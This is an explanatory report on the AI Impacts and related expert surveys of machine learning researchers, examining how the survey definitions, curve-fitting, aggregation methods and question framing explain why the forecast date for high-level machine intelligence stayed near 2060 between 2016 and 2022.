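# Why machine learning researchers' forecasts of human-level AI barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys

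## What did the surveys ask, and how were the answers turned into one date?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a person. Since 2016, research groups have several times asked people who publish at its main conferences when machines will be able to do all human work. In 2016, 2019 and 2022, the combined forecast gave an even chance of this by about 2060. Between the 2019 and 2022 surveys, the American company OpenAI built GPT-3, which could write plausible news articles and pick up new language tasks from a handful of examples. Over the same years, many AI safety researchers and users of forecasting platforms moved their own dates much earlier. It is puzzling that the machine learning researchers, who knew the technology best, apparently did not. Some of the stability could come from what the organisers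 asked and how they combined the replies, so this section examines both before the report looks for explanations in what researchers believed.

### The three surveys

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, ran the 2016 survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They published the main results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The team wrote to everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They left the survey's subject out of the invitation to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on it, and they offered to pay those who completed the survey. The survey took about 12 minutes, and each person saw only a random selection of the questions.

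*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up survey that Zhang and Dafoe ran with a different team in 2019. A technical error left some questions off the form for part of the sample, so the team sent out a corrected version the following March. Only 296 of the 524 replies were usable for forecasts. Of the rest, 214 people skipped the forecasting questions, 12 gave probabilities that did not rise over time, and two wrote text that could not be read as a number. These respondents formed a cross-sectional sample, meaning a fresh group of researchers drawn for one survey. The team also wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 to their earlier answers. This small panel sample shows how the same people's forecasts changed in three years.

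In 2022 Grace repeated the 2016 survey, this time with Ben Weinstein-Raun. Almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The organisers took researchers who had published at the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, split them at random between their own survey and another team's, and contacted those whose email addresses they could find. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys form a series called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The 2019 survey is not part of the series because its organisers reworded many questions.

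| | 2016 | 2019 (cross-sectional sample) | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Authors at NIPS and ICML 2015 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2018 | A random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2021 |
| Field dates | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | 16 September to 13 October 2019; corrected form 10 to 14 March 2020 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 |
| People contacted | 1,634 | 2,652 | About 4,271 |
| Replies | 352 | 524, of which 296 usable for forecasts | 738, some of them partial |
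| Response rate | 21% | 20% | 17% |

About one in five of the invited researchers answered each survey, so the results may not represent the views of the rest.

### Which AI systems existed when researchers answered

The dates when the surveys ran matter because three OpenAI systems, all language models or products built on one, changed public and professional opinion of AI during this period. A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word, and can then continue any text it receives.

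OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given a short opening, it could produce a page or more of coherent prose, with lapses such as fires burning under water. OpenAI feared misuse, so at first it released only a much smaller version. It released the full model in November 2019, a few weeks after most respondents to that year's survey had finished.

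GPT-3 followed at the end of May 2020, when OpenAI's researchers described it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Given a few examples of a task in ordinary text, it could attempt the next case without further training. Readers had difficulty telling its news articles from ones written by people. The model also demonstrated scaling, which means improving AI systems by training larger models on more data with more computing power. On 11 June 2020, OpenAI (2020) opened a private trial of a service built on the GPT-3 models, which outsiders could apply to use.

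OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free, on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025), 17 weeks after the 2022 survey closed. OpenAI had adapted it for conversation from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022), so the underlying model already existed when researchers answered the survey.

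The 2019 survey was completed before GPT-3 appeared, although the paper by Zhang and colleagues that reports it is dated 10 June 2022, two days before the 2022 survey opened. The last 2019 respondents had sent in their corrected forms by 14 March 2020, more than two months before the GPT-3 paper. The agreement between the 2016 and 2019 results therefore doesn't reflect how researchers reacted to GPT-3. Only the 2022 survey could capture that reaction, and its respondents had had two years to become familiar with the system.

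### The event that respondents had to date

The central question in 2016 and 2022 was about "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI. According to the full definition in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), HLMI is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply ...". Respondents were also told to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

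This is a very high bar, because "every task" means that the hardest remaining task sets the date. The wording is not limited to desk work, so if machines could translate, program and diagnose better than anyone but could not rewire an old house, HLMI would not have arrived. A researcher could therefore be impressed by GPT-3's prose and still see no reason to change their forecast for HLMI.

"Better and more cheaply" means that a machine must cost less than human workers as well as outperform them. A robot surgeon that outperformed every human surgeon at ten times the price would not qualify. "Unaided" excludes a machine that needs a person to check or finish its work.

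Asking about feasibility makes the dates earlier. Employers may take decades to buy machines, and laws may forbid their use, but respondents were supposed to ignore such delays and consider only when machines could do the work. Respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so someone who thought a great war might halt research for thirty years had to set that possibility aside. The published dates are therefore conditional, and a forecast that included such disasters would presumably be later.

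Grace and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding definition for the 2016 survey. An earlier survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, had asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 2016 definition required machines to beat people at everything, and the team pointed out that looser definitions should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. AI Impacts explained that the team made the change partly because they feared respondents to previous surveys had pictured a fairly low level of performance.

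In 2019, the panel sample saw the same definition again, but the cross-sectional sample saw an easier "human-level" version that covered almost all economically relevant tasks. In 2016 and 2022, some respondents were asked about the full automation of labour (FAOL) instead of HLMI. That question was about occupations rather than tasks, and respondents gave far later dates. The headline figure of about 2060 excludes those answers.

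### Two ways of asking for a date

The organisers wanted each respondent's uncertainty as well as an estimate, so they asked for three points on a probability curve rather than a single year. The curve runs from no chance today towards certainty in the far future. They randomly gave each respondent one of two forms of the question.

Half the respondents got the fixed-probabilities framing. In its 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts asked them how many years would pass before there was a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI. The other half got the fixed-years framing, and were asked how likely HLMI was to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Respondents gave systematically later forecasts when the years were fixed, although a perfectly consistent forecaster's answers to both framings would lie on the same curve of probability over time.

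The HLMI question asked about 40 years by mistake. It should have used 10, 20 and 50 years, like the other fixed-years questions. The organisers kept the error in later ESPAI rounds so that the answers stayed comparable. The 2019 team asked its cross-sectional sample about 50 years and its panel about 40.

### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent has supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Some people answered for fixed years and others for fixed probabilities, so the organisers could not simply average the numbers. A complete curve for each person solves this problem by giving that person's probability for any year. It also allows comparison between surveys. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a detailed review of the method, that "in 10 years" meant 2026 to someone answering in 2016 and 2032 to someone answering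 in 2022.

All three surveys used a gamma curve for this purpose. It starts at zero, climbs, and flattens out as it approaches 100%. Two numbers fix its form: the shape k, which governs how slowly the curve starts, and the scale θ, which stretches it along the time axis. The probability that HLMI exists within t years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 1. For each respondent a computer searches for the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three answers. "Closest" here means least squares: at each of the three points, take the gap between the stated probability and the curve, square it, add up the three squares, and make the total as small as possible.

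The median answers to the fixed-probabilities form in 2016 were 15, 40 and 100 years. If one person gave those answers, a gamma curve with shape 2 and a scale of 24.5 years would fit them closely.

| Years ahead | Stated probability | Probability on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10% | 13% |
| 40 | 50% | 49% |
| 100 | 90% | 91% |

The fit is good but generally inexact, because each curve has only two adjustable numbers and must fit three answers. Adamczewski checked the individual curves from the 2023 survey and found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of them. In bad cases, the curve matched two answers and missed the third, which was always the one at 10% or 90%. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98%. This happens because the fitting method squares gaps in probability, so a miss of five percentage points counts the same near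 certainty as near 50%, even though it can change the odds enormously near certainty. Adamczewski then replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly moved. Poor fitting is therefore unlikely to explain the stable dates, although the check used the 2023 data and not the earlier rounds.

The gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent a respondent's belief that HLMI may never come. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues warn against reading much into the far end of the curve.

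The curve also fills in answers that people did not give. Suppose a respondent to the fixed-years form puts the chance of HLMI at 1% in 10 years, 10% in 20 years and 30% in 40 years. This person has not given a date for a 50% chance, but a gamma curve that runs close to the three points reaches 50% after roughly 60 years, about 20 years past the last date in the question. That extrapolated date counts the same in the result as a 50% date that someone else wrote down.

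### From many curves to one date

The ESPAI team combined the respondents' individual curves into a single forecast by taking the mean of their probabilities for each future year. These averages form a new curve, and the 50% date is the calendar year in which that curve reaches 50%. It differs from the median respondent's date, the middle one when all the respondents' dates are put in order, and it need not match anyone's own forecast.

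In the 2016 survey, the curve reached 50% after 45 years, which gives 2061. In the 2022 survey, it reached 50% after about 37 years, and AI Impacts first reported the date as 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) later changed this to 2060 after small corrections to the code and data cleaning.

The 2019 team had planned to use the same procedure, then switched. They took the median of all respondents' shape numbers and the median of their scale numbers, and drew one gamma curve from the two medians. Zhang and colleagues said they preferred this method because earlier research suggested that it leads to more accurate forecasts, it is simpler to calculate, and a few extreme respondents have less influence on it. It also yields a steeper curve than the mean does, which makes the group look surer of the date. For the 2019 answers, the two methods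 gave very similar dates at the 50% point.

Different methods of combining the same answers can give slightly different dates. When the 2019 team applied their method to the 2016 answers, the 50% date came out at 2058 instead of 2061. That three-year gap is small for a forecast half a century ahead, but it is larger than the change between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so anyone comparing surveys has to check that the dates were calculated the same way. The 2019 figure of 2060 is based on a different definition as well as a different method, so its close match with the 2016 and 2022 figures is partly luck.

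### What the confidence band covers

In published charts of the aggregate forecast, the shaded band around the line estimates how much the forecast depends on who happened to reply. The organisers produced it by a method called bootstrapping, in which a computer draws a new group of the same size from the actual respondents, picking some people more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the aggregate curve. In 2016 and 2019 they repeated this 10,000 times. The band contains the middle 95% of the recalculated results.

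The band shows how precisely the survey estimates the average view of people like those who answered. It narrows as more people reply, even if they disagree as much as before. Grace and colleagues made this point about their much larger 2023 sample, where the band was visibly thinner than in 2022 although the forecasts had not converged. Adamczewski found that the middle 70% of answers in the 2023 survey on the chance of HLMI within 40 years ran from 10% to 95%. A band drawn to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the entire chart.

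Resampling the people who replied gives no information about those who did not, about how different wording would have affected the answers, or about whether the respondents are wrong.

### An example with three respondents

A miniature survey shows how the averaging works, and how it can hide a change of mind. Let there be three respondents, A, B and C, whose own 50% points lie 10, 40 and 200 years away. Give each of them the simplest gamma curve, the one with shape 1, also known as an exponential curve. For a person whose 50% point is m years away, the probability of HLMI within t years is then

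F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

After m years the chance is one half, after 2m years three quarters, and so on. The mean curve crosses 50% when the three probabilities add up to 150%. At 36 years they are:

- A: 1 − 2^(−36/10) = 91.8%
- B: 1 − 2^(−36/40) = 46.4%
- C: 1 − 2^(−36/200) = 11.7%

The probabilities total 149.9% and average 50.0%, so the group's 50% date is about 36 years ahead. The middle respondent's own 50% date is 40 years ahead.

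Now suppose that, after seeing a new AI system, A alone halves the estimate from 10 years to 5. At 31 years, A's probability is 1 − 2^(−31/5) = 98.6%, B's is 41.6% and C's is 10.2%. The mean is 50.1%, so the group's date has moved from about 36 years away to about 31.

A's date has fallen by half but the group's by only about 15%, because A already gave HLMI an 88.3% chance of existing within 31 years. The new estimate raises that chance by about ten percentage points, which raises the average of the three respondents by just over three. However early a respondent's date is, the probability they contribute to the average can't exceed 100%.

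Repeating the calculation for other changes of mind, and with the 2019 method alongside, gives the following dates.

| Who halves their estimate | 50% points of A, B and C (years) | 50% point of the mean curve (years) | 50% point from median parameters (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10, 40, 200 | 36 | 40 |
| Only A | 5, 40, 200 | 31 | 40 |
| Only B | 10, 20, 200 | 25 | 20 |
| Only C | 10, 40, 100 | 31 | 40 |
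| All three | 5, 20, 100 | 18 | 20 |

With median parameters, changing A's or C's forecast does not move the group's date at all, because all three curves have the same shape here and the date depends only on B's scale. With the mean, A and C have some effect, but the date still depends most on B, whose probability is near 50% when the group's curve crosses that level.

A general change of mind would show up under either method, since halving everybody's estimate halves the group's date. A change only among researchers who already expected HLMI soon can go largely unseen in that date, but it would show up better at the early end of the curve. When only A's estimate falls, from 10 years to 5, the mean curve reaches 10% at 2.1 years instead of 3.7, a drop of more than 40%.

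## How far did the expected date move between 2016 and 2022?

The 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, when both dates are calculated the same way. Other figures for these surveys are in circulation, and they give different answers. Comparing 2061 with 2059 suggests the date moved two years earlier, while comparing 2057 with 2060 suggests it moved three years later.

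| Survey and version | 50% date | Years remaining | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, original result | 2061 | 45 | Mean of the respondents' curves |
| 2016, the 2019 team's reanalysis | 2058 | 42 | Median parameters |
| 2016, comparison with another survey | 2057 | 41 | Probably the median respondent |
| 2019, fresh sample, "human-level" definition | 2060 | 41 | Median parameters |
| 2022, original result | 2059 | 37 | Mean of the respondents' curves |
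| 2022, corrected result | 2060 | 38 | Mean of the respondents' curves |

The 2057 figure comes from the paper in which Grace and colleagues reported the 2016 survey. They compared their respondents with those of the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who had put an almost identical question to a wider range of specialists. The median date was 2061 among Walsh's AI experts and 2065 among the roboticists. Grace and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at 2057, but they describe the comparison in a footnote as one between medians, so the figure is presumably the median of individual respondents' dates rather than the 50% date of the averaged curve.

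Only two comparisons in the table use the same method for both surveys. In one, the expected date moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, and in the other it moved from 2058 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2019 survey.

### The 2019 comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the two-year difference between their 2019 sample and the 2016 respondents. They randomly shuffled the labels "2016" and "2019" among the respondents many times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed by at least as much as the real ones. This happened about 60% of the time on one measure of difference and 65% on another, so the change was far from statistically significant. The two groups' curves were never more than about four percentage points apart between 2019 and 2080.

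The fresh sample's easier definition required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, and it set no condition about cost. Researchers with the same beliefs as the 2016 respondents should therefore have given an earlier date. The fresh sample's date was two years later, which could mean that opinion had become slightly more cautious. However, respondents probably do not weigh definitions so precisely, since those in 2016 put the full automation of labour more than 70 years after HLMI, although the two events are nearly the same.

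The panel avoids this problem because it saw the 2016 definition again. In *2022 AI expert survey results*, Stein-Perlman (2022) accepted the panel's answers as comparable with those from 2016, but warned that some of the other 2019 answers might not be.

In 2016, the 49 people in the panel put the 50% date for HLMI at 2062, 46 years away. Three years later they put it at 2076, 57 years away. This is the largest shift in any of the comparisons, and it is toward a later date, although a reader might expect rapid progress to bring the date closer. The shift was not significant at the usual 5% level, because shuffling produced a difference at least as large about 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of people. The panel's two curves were almost 19 percentage points apart at their widest, so the result is compatible with a substantial change of mind as well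 as with none.

The panel's original answers show where the shift came from. Each person got the same form of the question both times, and the two groups responded differently.

| Question | Median answer in 2016 | Median answer in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed probabilities (27 people)** | | |
| Years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
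| **Fixed years (22 people)** | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

In the fixed-probabilities group, the median answer for a 50% chance corresponds to 2063 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2019 survey, so these people moved slightly earlier if they moved at all. The fixed-years group moved much further, toward later dates. Their median chance of HLMI was 22% by 2056 when asked in 2016, but only 10% by 2059 when asked in 2019, even though the deadline was three years later. When the team tested the two groups separately, the change was significant for fixed years (p = 0.03) but not for fixed probabilities (p = 0.86). A single result of that strength from 22 people, among several tests, is weak evidence that machine learning researchers in general had become more pessimistic.

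All of these answers predate GPT-3. They suggest the forecast date was steady, or perhaps moving later, before the period when one would most expect it to move earlier.

### The unpublished panel from 2022

According to AI Impacts, in 2022 the organisers contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and asked each person the same questions as before. This could have shown how the same researchers' forecasts changed from before GPT-3 to after it.

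The panel's HLMI forecasts appear never to have been published. The results page, last updated in May 2023, describes the panel but reports none of its answers, and the later paper on the 2023 survey doesn't report them either. The only figure made public was about support for safety research, and it appeared in a reply to a forum question.

Researchers may have moved their dates later between 2016 and 2019, as the first panel did, and then earlier after GPT-3. The two changes could have canceled out, leaving the 2016 and 2022 results almost equal. The surveys of fresh samples can't rule this out, because the 2019 team asked its fresh sample about a different event.

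### The 10% dates

The date by which the aggregate forecast gives a 10% chance of human-level AI matters to anyone who has to prepare for an early arrival. In the 2016 survey, that date was 2025, nine years away. In the 2022 survey, it was 2029, according to an appendix in which Grace and colleagues compare the ESPAI rounds. The 10% date moved four years later, even though the 50% date moved one year earlier.

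| Comparison | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, mean of the curves | 2025 | | 2029 |
| Fresh samples, median parameters | 2032 | 2034 | |
| Panel, median parameters | 2037 | 2042 | |

The method affects the 10% date much more than the 50% date. The same 2016 answers give 2025 using the mean and 2032 using median parameters, which are less sensitive to a few very early forecasts. In each row of the table, the date moved later.

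The 10% date moved later, but the wait until that date shrank from nine years to about seven, so the change does not necessarily mean that researchers had become more doubtful about an early arrival. Someone in 2022 who still gave 2025 would have been forecasting a 10% chance of HLMI within three years, which is a bolder forecast than a 10% chance within nine.

### One year earlier or eight years closer?

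The same ambiguity affects the 50% date, and the organisers have described the change in two ways. On 4 August 2022, the day after the survey closed, Grace (2022) wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the timeline had "become about eight years shorter", because the years remaining had fallen from 45 to 37. In the paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote that the expected date "moved only one year earlier" between 2016 and 2022. One year of the difference comes from the correction of 2059 to 2060. The rest arises because the first figure compares the years remaining at each survey, while the second compares calendar dates.

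Readers disagreed about how much the date had changed. Grace (2022) posted the announcement on LessWrong, a forum whose members often discuss the risks of AI, and a commenter, aog, concluded that most machine learning researchers "haven't updated significantly on the last five years of progress". Another commenter, gwern, thought that the change was larger than it looked. If forecasters always predicted that AI was a fixed number of years away, an idea gwern mentioned but did not believe, the date should have moved from 2061 to 2067. It moved to 2059 instead, which gwern counted as a net change of eight years. Gwern wondered whether the recent scaling of AI models had caused a one-off shift.

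Both readings depend on what researchers would have said if they had not changed their minds. The eight-year fall in years remaining overstates the change, because six of those years are the time that passed between the surveys. Someone who expects a bridge to open in 2030 has to wait eight years in 2022 and two in 2028, but has not become more optimistic.

The calendar date is a better guide, but it slightly understates the change. In 2016, respondents gave HLMI some chance of arriving before 2022. It did not arrive, so a consistent forecaster should spread that probability over the later years, which makes the 50% date later even if the forecaster learns nothing else. An unchanged date therefore implies that something else brought the forecast forward.

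### An illustration: the 2016 forecast after six years without HLMI

The size of this effect can be estimated with a short calculation. Let T be the number of years from 2016 until HLMI arrives, and let F(t) be the probability that it arrives within t years. If it has not arrived after s years, the probability that it arrives within t years of 2016 becomes

P(T ≤ t | T > s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

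The new 50% date, called the conditional median, is the point t* at which this probability equals one half. Rearranging gives

F(t*) = (1 + F(s)) / 2

The forecaster has to go past the 50% mark on the original curve by half of the probability that the curve gave to the s years that have since passed. Here s is 6, the number of years between the surveys.

The full 2016 curve is an average of many individual curves, but two simple curves can approximate it. A gamma curve with shape 1.23 and a scale of 49 years matches both published points, 10% after nine years and 50% after 45. An exponential curve also reaches 50% after 45 years, but it reaches about 13% after nine years instead of 10%.

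| Step | Gamma curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI by 2022 | 6.3% | 8.8% |
| Point on the original curve that becomes the new 50% mark | 53% | 54% |
| Years from 2016 to that point | 48.6 | 51 |
| New 50% date | 2065 | 2067 |

A group that in 2022 still held its 2016 beliefs, and had learned only that HLMI had not arrived, would therefore have given a date of about 2065 to 2067. The actual answer was 2060, five to seven years earlier. The exponential curve gives gwern's figure of 2067 because its expected remaining wait stays the same however long the wait has already lasted.

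The gamma curve also accounts for the change in the 10% date. After six years without HLMI, its 10% point moves from 2025 to about 2029, which matches the 2022 survey. The passage of time alone would produce this later date, so it is not a sign of growing scepticism. Nor is it a sign that researchers who already expected HLMI soon had moved their dates much closer, which would have shown up most clearly at this end of the curve.

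The five to seven years may be an upper estimate, because the calculation relies on the early part of the averaged curve, where a few respondents with very short timelines have a lot of influence. In the reanalysis by Zhang and colleagues, the 2016 curve gives HLMI only a 2% chance of arriving by 2025. On that curve, six years without HLMI would move the 50% date by less than a year, so the small change between surveys would need almost no explanation.

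The calculation also treats the respondents as one forecaster. A single forecaster weighing several theories would lose confidence in those that predicted HLMI before 2022, but a survey counts every respondent equally, however badly their earlier forecast turned out. If each respondent updated their own curve and the organisers averaged the results again, the group's date would usually move less than the formula implies.

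Sampling error also makes the size of the shift uncertain. The HLMI dates come from 259 responses in 2016 and 461 in 2022. Judging by the spread of answers in the 2023 survey, respondents' probabilities for a given year might have a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points. The standard error of the average would then be about 2.3 points in 2016 and 1.7 in 2022. The curve rises by about one point a year near the middle, so these errors correspond to roughly the same number of years. The difference between the two surveys' dates would therefore have a standard error of about three years and a 95% margin of about six.

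On this rough estimate, a one-year change is indistinguishable from no change, and the surveys could easily have missed a real shift of five years. They are stronger evidence against a large shift. If every respondent had halved their estimate of the time remaining, the 2022 date would have been in the mid-2040s. The 2023 survey produced a date of 2047, so the method could detect a shift of that size.

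### Which other answers changed

Forecasts of what would happen after HLMI were also stable. Both surveys asked about an "intelligence explosion", the idea that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents judged how likely this argument was to be broadly correct and gave probabilities for two related outcomes. The table uses the figures that AI Impacts published with the 2022 results.

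| Question | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% |
| Median chance of AI vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% |
| Share who gave the intelligence explosion argument at least an "about even" chance | 51% | 54% |
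| Share who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 69% |

Some answers changed in ways these medians don't show. The share of respondents who considered the argument "likely" rose from 17% to 26%, but the share who chose "quite likely", the highest category, fell from 12% to 7%. The answers are also weak evidence of when respondents expected HLMI, because respondents answered on the assumption that it already existed.

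Support for safety research, meaning work mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI, changed much more. The share of respondents who wanted "much more" priority for it rose from 14% to 33%, while the share who chose "more" stayed at 35%. Respondents had also become less hopeful about the effects of HLMI. Their median probability of an "extremely good" outcome for humanity fell from 20% to 10%, although the median for an "extremely bad" one, such as human extinction, stayed at 5%. The expected HLMI date was therefore stable even though researchers' answers to some other questions changed.

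Part of the rise in support for safety research may be due to who took part. Markus Anderljung, a member of the 2019 team, noticed that the 2022 survey prominently displayed the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and asked whether this had attracted sympathetic respondents. Stein-Perlman, who helped analyse the 2022 data, replied that the team had no data on this and no good way to measure it.

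Only one figure from the 2022 panel of recontacted researchers has been published. In the comments on Grace's LessWrong post, a member of the survey team reported that 59% of the panel wanted safety research to have more priority, compared with 69% of the main sample. If the panel had started near the 2016 average of 49%, about half of the overall increase would have come from researchers changing their minds and the other half from differences between the old and new respondents. The team had not yet looked up the panel's 2016 answers, so its actual starting point is unknown.

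## Does the result depend on how the question was worded?

Yes, and the differences are far larger than the one- or two-year changes between surveys. In the 2023 survey, respondents put HLMI 17 years later when asked how likely it was by given years than when asked in which year it would reach given probabilities. Respondents asked when every occupation, rather than every task, would be automated gave a 50% date almost 70 years later. These questions should have the same answer, so both differences are framing effects, caused by wording alone. The 50% date for automating every occupation also moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the date for HLMI barely moved.

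### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

Because respondents were randomly assigned, the two groups should have held the same beliefs on average, but their median answers were far apart even before curve fitting. The 2016 figures below come from AI Impacts and the 2023 figures from Adamczewski.

| Median answers about HLMI | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed probabilities** | | |
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 5 |
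| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 20 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 50 |
| **Fixed years** | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | 50% |

In 2016, the fixed-probabilities group reached a 50% chance at 40 years, while the fixed-years group gave only a 30% chance by then. In 2023, one group reached 50% at 20 years and the other at 40. AI Impacts had already seen the same pattern when it tested most of the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

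The split also explains why the 2016 survey's date is sometimes given as 2057. According to AI Impacts, that is the median answer to the fixed-probabilities form alone, which earlier surveys had used. It covers only half of the 2016 sample, while the 2022 survey's date of 2060 covers the whole sample, so the two dates are not directly comparable.

The 2016 and 2019 teams both measured the effect with a regression, a method that estimates how much each of several characteristics contributes to an outcome while holding the others constant. The outcome was the natural logarithm of the number of years until a respondent's 50% point. On this scale, a coefficient β multiplies the number of years by e^β, so the percentage change is

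100 × (e^β − 1)

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues reported a coefficient of −0.341 for the fixed-probabilities form, which means that form shortened the forecast wait by about 29% (e^(−0.341) ≈ 0.71). The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.044), with a 95% interval from 1% to 49%. The true effect may also be larger than 29%, because the team standardised the regression's inputs (put them on a common scale) but did not say whether this included the yes-or-no variable for the form of the question. If it did, the coefficient covers only about half the distance between the two groups, and the full effect is nearer 49%.

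Zhang and colleagues found a coefficient of −0.570 in their fresh 2019 sample and described it as timelines "57% shorter". The correct figure is 43%, because e^(−0.570) is 0.57, which means 57% of the wait remains. The team seems to have read the coefficient directly as a percentage, which works only for small coefficients. For someone who answered 60 years on the fixed-years form, the model would predict about 34 years on the other form, not 26.

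Zhang and colleagues also warn that none of their significant regression results would remain significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, and they ask anyone citing the results to mention this. The correction reduces the risk of false positives when running many tests by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests. The p-value for the form of the question was about 0.004, judging by the published coefficient and standard error. The threshold would be about 0.003 counting only the 16 predictors in that model, so the result narrowly fails. However, chance is an unlikely explanation because the team had assigned the form at random and already expected an effect in this direction from the 2016 survey.

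AI Impacts' report on the 2022 survey gave a combined HLMI date but no separate dates for the two forms of the question. The clearest measurement of the difference comes from the 2023 survey, in which 1,714 people answered the HLMI question. Grace and colleagues found that the aggregate forecast reached 50% after 17 years (2040) when people were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and after 34 years (2057) when they were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. The published combined date was 2047.

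Nobody knows which form of the question produces more accurate forecasts. Psychologists who study forecasting had already documented differences between the two forms, but Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in that research on which to prefer, so they averaged the answers to both. The familiar date of about 2060 therefore comes from averaging inconsistent answers from two groups of researchers.

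The share of respondents who got each wording could also affect the result. If the gap between the two wordings were as large as in 2023 and every respondent counted equally, a sample in which 55% of people happened to get the fixed-years wording would have a 50% date about a year later than an evenly split sample. That difference is as large as the change in the HLMI date between 2016 and 2022.

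### Tasks or occupations

Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues published the aggregate forecasts for all three ESPAI rounds in their paper on the 2023 survey.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% date for FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Years remaining | 122 | 142 | 93 |
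| 10% date for FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Years between the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL | 77 | 104 | 69 |
| Responses to the FAOL question | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The two questions should have nearly the same answer, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts concluded that HLMI logically cannot come before FAOL, yet respondents put HLMI decades earlier. In the 2016 fixed-probabilities group, the median forecast for HLMI (40 years) was even earlier than the one for automating a single occupation, AI researcher (50 years). Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves, but random assignment should have made the groups agree on average. Grace and colleagues call the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable", but they still find the gap surprising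 and do not know what causes it.

One possible cause of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so respondents to the FAOL question may have allowed for wars and other disasters. This could not explain much of the gap. In 2016, the median chance given for 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, a thousandfold difference. For disruption alone to explain that, respondents would have had to think there was about a 99.9% chance of a disaster derailing science within 20 years.

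The order of the questions is a more promising explanation for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Before respondents estimated when FAOL would happen, they estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. In 2016, their median estimates for that occupation were 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of automation. For FAOL they were 50, 90 and 200 years. Respondents apparently thought of a job that would be very difficult to automate, then gave roughly the same dates for all jobs. The HLMI question did not prompt respondents to think of the hardest case, although "every task" includes it.

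Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. The jobs respondents named in 2023 offer little support for this. The largest categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77), healthcare (56) and management (49), and of these only healthcare involves much physical skill. Another suggestion is that respondents took full automation to mean that employers had adopted the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. The survey had no question that could test this.

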